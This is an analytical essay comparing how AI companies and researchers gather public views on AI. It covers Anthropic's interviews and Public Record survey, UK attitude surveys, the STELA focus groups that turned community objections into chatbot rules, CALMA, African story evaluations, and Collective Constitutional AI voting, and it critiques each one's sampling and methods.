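For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people whose Claude accounts were at least two weeks old to be interviewed by a version of Claude for 10 to 15 minutes about what they wanted from AI. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how researchers set the goals and edit the questions Claude drafts. Claude then asks each person these questions and follows up based on their replies. In all, 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages and 159 countries.

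The central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Later the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against this vision or the person's values. Claude also sorted the transcripts, assigning each person one main hope but every worry they had mentioned.

The largest group of respondents, 18.8 per cent, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Personal transformation, which covers anything from therapy to companionship, came next with 13.7 per cent, then managing daily life (13.5), free time (11.1) and financial independence (9.7). Only 9.4 per cent hoped mainly for a change in society, such as cures for diseases or an end to poverty. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3), loss of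 human autonomy (21.9) and a decline in people's ability to think (16.3). About 5 per cent mentioned bias and discrimination, and 11 per cent had no worries.

The follow-up questions affected these figures. Many people began by talking about productivity, then talked about their families when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. An office worker in Colombia was pleased to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Interviewing has a real advantage here, because a form with a single question would have recorded a wish for efficiency. But the follow-up question also encouraged people to look past their work, so Anthropic's conclusion that people want to live better, "not simply work faster", rests partly on how the interviewer asked.

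Hopes varied with the wealth of a region. Starting a business mattered most in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Central Asia. Learning was the main hope of 14 per cent of people in Central Asia and 13 per cent in South Asia, against 8 per cent worldwide, and many of them mentioned a shortage of teachers or the price of tutors. North Americans were especially likely to want help managing their lives. East Asia, which does not fit a simple division into rich and poor, had the highest shares for personal transformation (19 per cent) and financial independence (15 per cent). People there often connected money with a duty to look after their parents.

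People in poorer regions also worried less. In sub-Saharan Africa 18 per cent had no concerns, compared with 8 per cent in North America. Claude rated the attitude to AI as negative in about 24 per cent of transcripts from sub-Saharan Africa and 36 per cent of those from Western Europe. ("Negative" seems to include neutral, since the worldwide figures of 67 per cent positive and 33 per cent negative add up to 100.) Anthropic suggests that Claude users in poorer countries may be unusually keen on new technology, that people there may see technology as a way to get ahead, or that AI may not yet have reached enough workplaces to threaten anyone's job. If the last explanation is right, the lack of worry is weak evidence about the risk.

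An entrepreneur in Uganda told the interviewer that funding is very hard to get for someone from Africa, and that building technology that works was probably the only way into the market. The obstacle here is that investors put their money elsewhere, and AI is a way around it. The case is much like that of the benefits claimant who asks only for speed. An analyst could reasonably file the answer under "entrepreneurship", but that label gives no reason to ask what this person would want if a loan were available.

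### What the interviews leave out

Anthropic acknowledges that it interviewed active users who already found AI worth using, and that it asked about hopes before worries, which may have made people focus on the positive. About 38,000 of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, so a worldwide percentage mostly describes richer countries. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence claiming that 67 per cent of people view AI positively so that it referred to 67 per cent of interviewees.

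For *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude infer people's occupations from what they mentioned, then used the typical pay for each occupation because the interviewer had not asked what they earned. People in the best-paid and worst-paid jobs reported the largest gains in productivity. The worst-paid group included a delivery driver who was setting up an online shop. About a quarter of the interviews also indicated who had gained from the extra productivity. Among people early in their careers, 60 per cent said that they had benefited themselves, compared with 80 per cent of senior professionals. Anthropic warns that the inferences may be wrong and recommends checking them with surveys that ask direct questions.

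Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object to using AI as the interviewer. A human researcher's background affects what people will say. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with another person who did. A good researcher also considers how she influences the conversation and tells readers about it. Cotter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot do this, and that lacking a personal history does not make it neutral, because its training data carry dominant views and stereotypes.

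I expect the effect to run both ways, since several of Anthropic's interviewees valued AI because it did not judge them, and a person ashamed of a debt may prefer to tell a machine. A harder problem is that the machine was the company's own product. In an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic listed as a limitation that participants knew an AI system was interviewing them about AI. Nearly 98 per cent of them rated the conversation favourably, which is encouraging about the format but does not show what they held back.

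### A survey of 51,993 Americans

The second study reached people who do not use AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel, aged 16 and over, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race in each state, then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the census. Anthropic (2026) published the findings as *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*.

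Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. Forty-eight per cent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36 per cent chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23 per cent. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64 per cent were worried about job losses, 56 per cent about becoming dependent on AI for thinking, and 52 per cent about misinformation.

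Anthropic also asked whom people trusted to decide how AI is developed and used. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies, the lowest of any institution listed, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. About seven in ten wanted the government to play a part in developing and regulating AI. Forty-seven per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures for making AI serve humanity.

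### Why the two studies disagree

Curing disease was the most popular hope in the survey, at 48 per cent, but in the interviews it was only one part of a category that attracted 9.4 per cent. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. A healthy person may well think of email when asked what AI would do "for you", but of cancer when asked about hopes for AI in general. The counting also matters, because each interviewee had one main hope while each survey respondent had three choices. If respondents had picked three of the 17 items at random, each item would have scored about 18 per cent. Making life easier, at 23 per cent, is only a little above that level, while curing disease is far above it.

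A list also reminds people of possibilities. More than a third of Americans chose help for people with disabilities, and it is hard to say how many would have thought of it unprompted. But whoever writes the list decides which possibilities people are reminded of. A list would have helped the mothers in Arnstein's surveys if it had included health insurance, but not if it had offered only different kinds of playground.

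Job losses worried 64 per cent of people in the survey and 22 per cent in the interviews. The sample accounts for some of the gap, since Americans who used AI at work every day were less likely to be worried (54 per cent) than those who did not use it at all (70 per cent). Yet 54 per cent is still more than twice the share of North American interviewees who brought up jobs or the economy, which was about 25 per cent. The two groups are different people, but the comparison suggests that the question mattered more than the sample. The survey named job loss and asked how worried people were on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, whereas interviewees had to raise the subject themselves.

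A developer who read only the interviews might build a better assistant for busy professionals, while one who read only the survey might fund medical research and expect stricter liability law. Both studies also covered only hopes that involve AI. Surveys about how a chatbot should answer, such as OpenAI's survey on model behaviour or the PRISM dataset, are narrower still.

Anthropic says its interviews help shape how it builds Claude, and it followed them with a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing. It also says that AI companies alone should not set the direction of AI. The interviews are consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and the respondents who do not trust AI companies have no control over what Anthropic does with their answers.

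### Differences by race, income and gender identity

Anthropic's published results do not break the answers down by race, although YouGov set racial quotas. Anthropic stresses how little Americans differ by party, region and education. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute commissioned a British survey designed to look for the differences that such averages can hide. In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen questioned a panel that it had recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The sample was 3,513 UK residents (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

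The survey's organisers recruited extra people from three groups that surveys tend to miss: people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and people from minority ethnic groups. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39 per cent of the general population. People on lower incomes saw less benefit than people on higher incomes in all eight uses of AI that the survey described. Asking about specific uses helps because someone can welcome AI that reads cancer scans but dislike AI that scans faces in the street.

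Extra recruitment matters because a group's margin of error depends on how many of its own members answer. Suppose only 200 Black people had answered the question on facial recognition. The margin would be about seven percentage points either way, so a gap of 18 points would still be convincing but a gap of five would not. Even very large surveys can include few people from small groups. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, had 12,903 participants, of whom 1,838 were Black, 79 Native American and 30 Pacific Islander or Alaska Native. The margin for 79 people is about 11 points. Weighting can make their answers count for more in the national total, but it adds no information about the views of people who didn't take part.

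The smallest samples show some of the widest gaps. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and AI chatbots, 33.3 per cent of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5 per cent of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3 per cent of everyone else. Only 60 LGBTQ+ people took part, and the percentages imply that about 20 of them were transgender, so one person changing their mind would move the transgender figure by roughly five points. Research cited in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, also found that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the United States tend to view AI more negatively than members of dominant groups.

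An average for all LGBTQ+ people would have hidden this. Overall, 60 per cent felt positive about chatbots, so a company could have reported that the community was broadly in favour.

### How the press and researchers describe harm to Black communities

Survey designers often take their lists of hopes and harms from journalism and earlier research. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, compared what these two sources treat as the problem. They collected 28 articles and reports from the media and think tanks, and 91 computing research papers. For each one, they noted the harm described, the cause given, and the remedy proposed.

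The media pieces mostly described harm to society at large, such as unemployment or pollution from data centres (21 of 28). The research papers mostly described stereotyping and other faults in how AI systems represent Black people (62 of 91). The two groups differed most over causes. Of the media pieces, 25 blamed current policies and institutions and 21 blamed historical discrimination, with many blaming both. Of the papers, 55 traced the problem to biased training data and 30 gave no cause. Accordingly, 78 papers proposed technical improvements, while the media pieces most often called for regulation (13 of 28). Smith and colleagues write that no paper recommended regulation, although their table counts five that did.

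Smith and colleagues object that an article about testing a language model blames the data and recommends better data without explaining how the data became biased. They anticipate the reply that this is not very surprising in such an article, and they do not expect researchers to write like journalists. Another paper they discuss set out to test how well chatbots give financial advice to speakers of African American English, but its test sentences caricatured the dialect. Asking a few speakers of the dialect would have avoided this.

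Only 14 of the 91 papers involved Black communities directly, and only three treated community members as sources of knowledge. A field that studies people without consulting them risks what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, because its concepts for harm come from people who have not suffered it.

News values affect which stories journalists tell, so the study's 28 media pieces are poor evidence of what Black people think, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Their coding scheme for the media pieces included only two kinds of cause, historical and systemic. They also say they began with the conviction that anti-Black racism is structural rather than a fault in datasets. A survey that let Black Americans name harms in their own words would be a better guide to their views. The 5 per cent of Claude users who mentioned bias are not a substitute, because Anthropic did not report their race.

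### Can the gaps be attributed to history?

The history of policing in Black and Asian communities may well explain the British figures on facial recognition, but a survey carried out once cannot establish this on its own. People could also be reacting to a recent stop, to news reports that the software misidentifies darker faces, or to their opinion of the present government. Black and Asian people in Britain are younger on average and more likely to live in large cities, and either fact could affect their views.

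Researchers often try to separate the effects of demographics and beliefs statistically. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), based on a survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024, examines whether race, income and other characteristics still predict attitudes to AI after accounting for people's beliefs and identities. This method can show which beliefs go with which attitudes, but it is less suited to finding the influence of history. If past mistreatment made people distrust institutions, and that distrust makes them wary of AI, then comparing only people with equal trust removes the effect of the mistreatment. Race would seem not to matter, even though it had affected how much people trust institutions.

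According to the study of queer artists, the participants' decision not to use generative AI may have shaped their attitudes to it, as well as resulting from them.

*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), a well-known study by the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, offers an example of stronger evidence from medicine. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. The press exposed the experiment in 1972. The study examines whether the news damaged the health of other Black men by driving them away from doctors.

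They made three comparisons at once: before and after 1972, older Black men and other groups (Black women and white people), and places near Macon County and places far from it. To use invented numbers, suppose that after 1972 yearly visits to the doctor fell by 6 per hundred among older Black men near Tuskegee and by 2 among white men there, a difference of 4. Far away, they fell by 3 and 2, a difference of 1. Subtracting 1 from 4 leaves a drop of 3 visits per hundred that neither a nationwide change for Black men nor a local change for everyone can explain.

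Alsan and Wanamaker found that after the disclosure, older Black men mistrusted doctors more, saw them less often and died earlier. They estimated that Black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

These estimates are open to challenge because they assume that, without the disclosure, the gap between Black men and the other groups would have changed in the same way near Tuskegee as elsewhere. Health care in the South was changing quickly around 1972, as hospitals desegregated and public insurance expanded. If these changes reached older Black men in and around Alabama at a different pace, their effects could be mistaken for effects of the news. Distance from Tuskegee is also an imperfect measure of who was affected by the news, because people across the country could read it. Even so, critics can identify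 the assumption behind the estimates and look for data to test it.

None of the AI surveys described here has a design of this kind. Anthropic's interviews and its Public Record, the British survey, the two American surveys of attitudes and metaphors, and the study of LGBTQ+ chatbot users can show that groups differ, but not that history made them differ. Even Dong and colleagues, who ran experiments, could not assign people to receive benefits, so the gap they found between claimants and others is only a correlation.

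Later surveys could do better, because Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly, aiming for about 1,000 people in most states. If news broke of a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, researchers could compare Black and white residents' answers in that state from before and after the news, then do the same in other states. They would need results by race, and would probably have to combine several neighbouring states, because a sample of 1,000 may include only about a hundred Black residents.

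The cause of the worry affects what a police force or developer should do next. If Black Londoners worry about facial recognition because the software makes more mistakes with their faces, more accurate software should reassure them. If they worry because of how the police have used every earlier tool, greater accuracy might worry them more, since it would give officers they distrust a more effective way to find them.

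## Focus groups that turn community judgements into rules for chatbots

The British survey found that Black and Asian people were more concerned about facial recognition than the general population, but could not establish why. In a focus group, a moderator can ask people for their reasons. STELA, the Google DeepMind study behind the conversation about a doctoral scholarship, used focus groups to find out what people from four communities in the United States disliked in a chatbot's answers, and turned their objections into rules. The sessions ran from December 2022 to March 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, so many participants had probably never used a similar chatbot.

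### From a list of insults to 38 rules

Before meeting any participants, Bergman and colleagues recruited four experts on abusive speech, one for each community. Each expert listed themes and examples of language that demeans the community, such as calling Latina/o/x people "illegals". The researchers used these themes to prompt Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to write both sides of conversations in which a user provokes a chatbot into a bad answer. They mostly prompted for veiled or well-meaning prejudice, because they wanted borderline cases that would start a discussion. Chinchilla wrote hundreds of conversations per theme. The researchers discarded the plainly harmless and the very offensive ones, shortened or reworded some of the others, and kept six to ten for each session.

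An outside company recruited 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants. Each community had two 90-minute video sessions, with different people in each. Participants first read the conversations on their own, rated the chatbot's answers on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and gave their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a professional moderator and rated it again without seeing one another's scores. Their only chance to change the agenda came in each community's first session, when the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the replies in preparing the second.

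Two of the researchers took notes and wrote a provisional rule for each complaint or suggested improvement. They kept rules that only one of them had spotted. They then merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Four experts in qualitative research, again one per community, checked that the rules were clear and faithful to what the participants had said.

### What happens to a remark on the way

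One participant's complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." Other people made many choices in producing that rule. An expert supplied the themes, and the researchers wrote the prompt, picked the conversation out of hundreds and possibly edited it. A recruiter found the participant, and a moderator steered the discussion. One researcher classed the remark as a complaint about the answer rather than a comment on the study, and worded the rule. A colleague compared it with a second set of notes, and an outside expert reviewed the result.

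The rule is a fair summary, but it covers every conversation a chatbot might have, while the participant was describing how one answer came across. It also replaces "mean" with "rude", although a polite answer can still be mean. And it protects only the user, while the participant may have minded what the answer implied about someone else. The researchers kept participants' reasons and showed them to the reviewing experts, who should have caught any serious misreading. At none of the four stages did the researchers ask the participants whether the rule was what they meant.

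Merging rules changed them further. The Latina/o/x sessions produced a rule against making assumptions about users, and the Southeast Asian sessions produced one against assuming users' preferences. The women's version was milder and prohibited only "too many" assumptions. The merged rule forbids assuming "any qualities about the user" that the user has not stated. Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from guessing that someone who needs help with fractions for tomorrow's lesson is a child, which the women's version would have allowed.

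Developers had arrived at a similar rule independently. Anthropic's 2023 *Claude's Constitution* includes several instructions to avoid sounding condescending, preachy or accusatory, which the company added because its trained model sometimes became "judgmental or annoying" when applying the other principles. The STELA participant may have disliked the same kind of lecturing or something quite different, and the wording of the rule no longer shows which.

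Someone must then decide which answers count as rude. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) warns that applying a vaguely worded principle can itself be a moral judgement, which shifts some of the power to set norms from the public to whoever applies it, such as a paid rater or another AI model. Bergman and colleagues also worry that how well raters understand a community's rule depends on their own social and cultural knowledge.

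### The scholarship and the Black schools

In the scholarship conversation, the chatbot first says the user is likely to get a scholarship, then reverses its answer when the user mentions a degree and five years as a software engineer. One participant feared that this would be discouraging. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it could not judge and to refer the user to someone who could.

Developers already had similar rules on both points. Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, had a rule to draw only conclusions that the dialogue supported, and Claude's principles discouraged giving the impression of financial advice. But a chatbot can follow the Claude principle by refusing to discuss money, which leaves the applicant no better informed. The second participant wanted a referral to someone better placed to help. Most of what the focus group added is in reasons like these, which a developer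 who adopted only the 38 sentences would lose.

More is lost in an example from the African American sessions, in which a chatbot explains that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because of the digital divide, which it attributes to "socio-economic factors". One participant called this "partly correct", but said it ignored that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". Bergman and colleagues treat the remark as a request for context. The rules they discuss alongside it require the chatbot to note when an issue is nuanced and to point users towards useful resources. A chatbot could do both without mentioning schools, because a rule general enough for every conversation cannot include the specific cause the participant named or who they said was responsible.

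### Comparison with the developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with the published rulesets for Claude (57 rules), Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). Two researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories, and a rule could count in more than one. The table gives each category's percentage of the total.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
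| Impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Considerate | 12.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Honest | 10.6 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Formal | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Rights-respecting | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Deferential | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"Impartial" rules forbid slanted answers and prejudice for or against a group. "Humble" rules require the chatbot to allow for uncertainty and avoid unfounded assumptions. "Harmless" rules cover threats, harassment and stereotypes. "Deferential" rules require an AI system to put humanity's interests before its own.

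None of Claude's principles were classed as impartial, partly because of how the researchers sorted them. One principle asks for the response that is "least racist and sexist" and least discriminatory by language, religion, opinion or origin. It is close to a STELA rule against group prejudice, which the researchers counted as impartial, but their definition of "rights-respecting" also includes freedom from discrimination. Six of Claude's principles mention racism, discrimination or equal treatment. Counting all six as impartial would raise Claude's share to about 7 per cent, still only a third of STELA's.

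Repeating a rule also raises its category's share. Claude's list contains several near-copies of an instruction to choose the less harmful response, whereas the STELA researchers merged their duplicates. This difference matters little. If each STELA rule is counted once for every community that raised it, 18 of 99 entries are classed as impartial and 8 as harmless, which is close to the earlier proportions. The contrast in the table is therefore real, but its origin is not yet explained.

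All three developer rulesets are now out of date. Sparrow was a research model, and Meta has replaced Llama 2 several times. Anthropic rewrote Claude's ruleset in January 2026, and Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. Askell and colleagues keep seven absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefer judgement to strict rules. They list equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. Claude should give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business can switch this off for purposes such as debate practice. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) referred to the company's work on measuring and preventing political bias.

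Claude would therefore not score zero in a comparison made today. But the STELA participants wanted more than political balance. They also objected to a chatbot that upholds one culture as the norm, and an answer can quote both parties on immigration and still treat immigrants' customs as oddities. A ruleset that includes reasons should still suit STELA's material better than the old lists did, because it has room for what the participant said about Black schools.

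### How the four communities differed

Helpfulness was the largest category for the Southeast Asian participants, with 8 of their 30 entries. It tied with impartiality for the Latina/o/x participants (5 each out of 21) and with humility for the African American participants (5 each out of 27). The women's largest category was consideration (4 of 21), and they wanted answers to include people of different abilities, body types and backgrounds. After reading a conversation that attributed the wage gap to time taken off work for children, they pointed out that it overlooked women who cannot have children or do not want them. With totals this small, adding or removing one entry changes a share by three to five percentage points, so most of these gaps mean very little.

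The communities had also read different conversations. Only Latina/o/x participants asked the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", but the themes for their sessions already included suggestions that Latina/o/x people might be undocumented. Other groups might have objected just as strongly if they had seen the term. Only African American participants asked the chatbot not to infer race from skin colour, and only Southeast Asian participants asked it not to denigrate a group's culture or customs.

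The agreement among the communities is better evidence, because it appeared even though their conversations differed. All four wanted accurate information with sources, and no stereotypes, personal opinions or guesses about the user.

### Does a history of being disbelieved explain the rules?

Bergman and colleagues suggest a reason for the emphasis on impartiality and care. Women and people of colour in the United States often find that others ignore or doubt what they say about their own lives, which is a form of epistemic injustice. They may therefore especially want a chatbot not to do the same. The researchers say that the reasons "can only be conjectured", but their suggestion is plausible and fits with how one participant corrected the chatbot's bland account of the digital divide.

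The researchers' choice of conversations offers a simpler explanation. They asked a model for subtly prejudiced answers, some of them based on "statistics that suggest" something about a group. People who read half a dozen slanted, unsourced claims are likely to ask for impartiality, sources and more modesty. The researchers also removed the most offensive conversations, which gave participants less reason to propose rules against abuse. This selection could explain both STELA's high share for impartiality and its low share for harmlessness. It would also explain the lack of rules about AI seeking power, which was far from anything the participants had read.

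STELA had no comparison group either. If white men had read the same conversations and made the same complaints, a history of being disbelieved would explain very little. A proper test would need participants with and without that history, and conversations both about prejudice and about an unrelated topic such as tax returns. If being disbelieved does shape what people want from a chatbot, marginalised groups should ask for humility and impartiality more often than other people do, even in the conversations about tax. The organisers could also ask each participant how often doctors, teachers or officials had doubted their word, since experiences will vary widely within a group. Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic asked a broader sample of Americans to vote on rules, comes closer to a comparison group, but its procedure was so different that the two sets of results are hard to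 compare.

### The review that stayed out of the ruleset

After the first four experts checked the rules for faithfulness, a second outside review assessed the full set against legal standards, human rights principles and good practice in online safety. It found tensions between these standards and what participants wanted. Bergman and colleagues left its comments out of the published rules and their analysis because the review was not designed to defer to the participants.

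The Southeast Asian participants' rule against negative language about a group's customs could conflict with human rights law. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot whether her family may marry her off at fifteen because it is their custom. The rule would favour a mild answer, while human rights law would call for a blunt one. The participants had been thinking about chatbots insulting their food or religion, so they would very likely agree that the girl should get the blunt answer, but they never had the chance to add that exception to their rule.

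Keeping the second review separate was right for research, because readers can be sure that no lawyer has edited the 38 rules. A company that wanted to use them would still have to settle the conflicts. Bergman and colleagues think that deferring to experts may then be "a necessary corrective", since people do not always hold the most ethical preferences. This is the expert veto that Steingrüber and Baum left unresolved, and here the participants would not know that someone had used it. A fairly cheap remedy would have been another session with each community, where participants could answer the experts' objections. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of healthcare chatbots that draws on STELA, brings experts in earlier, combining community data with practitioners' views when it creates its categories, so disagreements can come up before the final version is written.

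Bergman and colleagues did not go beyond writing the rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether rules made with communities reduce harm better than a developer's own. They also concede that STELA was not fully participatory, since participants did not talk to the chatbot, propose rules or control the materials. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends discussions like STELA's to track changing norms, but adds that most developers lack incentives to share control with communities.

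### CALMA: participants decide what to judge

STELA's participants could judge only the conversations they were given. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tries to remove that limit by letting people hold their own conversations and name the qualities worth judging. It calls each quality an axis, and distinguishes the axis from the position an answer should take along it. For example, emotional warmth is an axis, and people who agree that it matters can still disagree about how warm a chatbot should be.

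Soni and colleagues tried the method on a chatbot set up to teach history to secondary school pupils in India. Eleven American students at MIT and 15 working professionals from India first learned the procedure on an unrelated example, so that the researchers would not suggest ideas about history to them. They then asked the chatbot whatever they liked. The students chose subjects such as the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, while the Indian participants asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Each person then labelled passages from their own conversations and from a small shared set, and grouped the labels. Finally, 6 of the students and 12 of the professionals met as separate groups to agree on a list of axes.

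The shared set included a short account of Thanksgiving, in which Pilgrims and Wampanoag people share a harvest meal. The students' labels for it ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but a researcher who only counted the word would have wrongly concluded that they agreed. The students mostly meant racial and cultural framing, while the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias.

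The students settled on six axes and the Indian group on eleven. Both lists included sources, empathy, a suitable level of difficulty and attention to different groups' perspectives. The Indian group also wanted teachers to be able to change the school of thought behind an answer, and it defined one axis, "Fact / Power", as accuracy plus an indication of the different sources of power behind a claim. The group was 15 English-speaking professionals who weren't chosen to represent India, so we can't safely attribute this definition to foreign rulers having long written the country's history. Soni and colleagues also warn against reading the lists as any community's preferences. The Indian group was larger, met online and lost time to technical faults, so its list may be longer only because it had less time to merge items.

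CALMA reduces the researchers' influence without removing it. Early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and the researchers changed the training until people labelled values instead. *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models* (Raman, 2024) argues that people who do not know the technology can contribute less, which is a good reason for training them. But the training also teaches them what the researchers count as a value. One participant doubted that anyone can separate an axis from a position on it, because our position on a question is what makes us notice it. This objection seems serious, since someone who has never felt left out of a history lesson may not think of inclusiveness as a quality to measure.

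The results also bear on the conjecture about being disbelieved. Soni and colleagues did not recruit either group for a history of marginalisation or show them conversations chosen for prejudice. Yet both groups asked for sources and several perspectives, and the students wanted the chatbot to admit what it did not know. Such wishes may be common among people who look closely at a chatbot's answers. But history lessons invite arguments about whose side gets told, so a chatbot that helps with tax returns would have been a better test.

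### Stories judged by five African communities

It is harder to write a rule about what is missing than to forbid something people have seen and disliked. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the problem with AI-generated stories was often what they left out. They generated 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes for five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, Kenya's Kikuyu and Luo, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Seven language models wrote the text, in Portuguese for Mozambique and in English for the others, and an image model made four pictures for each story.

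Nineteen people judged the stories for their own communities. After a week of practice, each worked through about 40 stories, marked the words and parts of pictures that did or did not fit, and gave every story a score from 0 to 100. They made 18,805 marks in total, and said that 86 per cent of the marked passages fitted their community, compared with 74 per cent of the marked parts of pictures. Each community then held three two-hour discussions: one about stories its members had agreed on, one about stories they had disagreed on, and one about the whole set. Unlike the STELA sessions, these discussions gave people time to work out why they disagreed, and they could change their minds or keep their views.

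The researchers identified five kinds of cultural detail that people in the discussions looked for: references such as names and foods, ways of doing things, fit with the occasion, local surroundings, and language. They also identified eight ways a story can go wrong. Some are plain errors. Sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories, and one AmaXhosa story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as food. Others take local knowledge to notice. A Xichangana participant explained that nobody keeps a hat on during a hospital consultation, because it is disrespectful, and another recognised the Portuguese as Brazilian from its use of the gerund. The remaining kinds are stereotypes, pictures that contradict the text, local words dropped into an otherwise generic story, and stories with hardly any local detail. An AmaXhosa participant described one of these last stories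 as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

These last two failures are hard to prevent together with a ruleset. A rule telling the model to include local names and foods would fix the generic story but cause the other failure, a Kikuyu name that felt "thrown in" among details from elsewhere. People from the community can tell whether local details belong in a story when they read it, but that judgement is hard to write as a rule a model could follow.

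Ochieng and colleagues gave five AI models the same scoring guide and compared their scores with the community's. For Luo stories the two agreed closely, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For Hausa stories the correlations were 0.67 to 0.80. For AmaXhosa stories they were 0.26 to 0.40, too low to rule out chance, although only two people had judged those stories, which made the community scores an unreliable standard. The models erred most on the Xichangana stories. Community members gave these an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the models scored them 35 to 45 points higher, so a developer who relied on the models would have thought the stories reasonably good. The four Xichangana judges did not agree closely on which stories were worse, but they agreed that nearly all of them were poor.

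Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that nineteen people cannot speak for five communities. All of the participants were between 18 and 44, while type 2 diabetes is most common among older people, who may have firmer views on matters such as wearing hats in hospitals. The study also did not test whether stories that are a better fit for a community help anyone manage the disease. It does offer a practical way to use scarce human judgement, in which community members score a sample first and an AI judge is used only for communities where its scores match theirs. Under this approach, people would have scored the rest of the Xichangana stories, because the AI judge's scores did not match those of community members.

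## Votes and ratings on how AI models should behave

In the STELA focus groups, researchers wrote the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about a thousand Americans propose rules and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting rules. OpenAI has since asked a similar number of people around the world to rank chatbot answers. Both companies had to combine thousands of individual judgements into one result, a step called aggregation. The method largely determines how much a view counts when only a small community holds it strongly.

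### Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not let them match by race. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted spam. The participants were therefore probably better informed about AI than most Americans.

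People voted on Polis, a website where participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, because no change to a model's principles could make it do so. This was sensible, but it meant that people could ask only for behavior that the training method could produce.

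To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software placed participants on a map, with people who had voted alike close together, and divided them into two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of people in each group who agree with it, multiplied across the groups:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

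A statement scores 1 if everyone accepts it and 0 if a whole group rejects it, however popular it is with other groups. This scoring is meant to stop a majority from overruling a group that strongly objects. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64.

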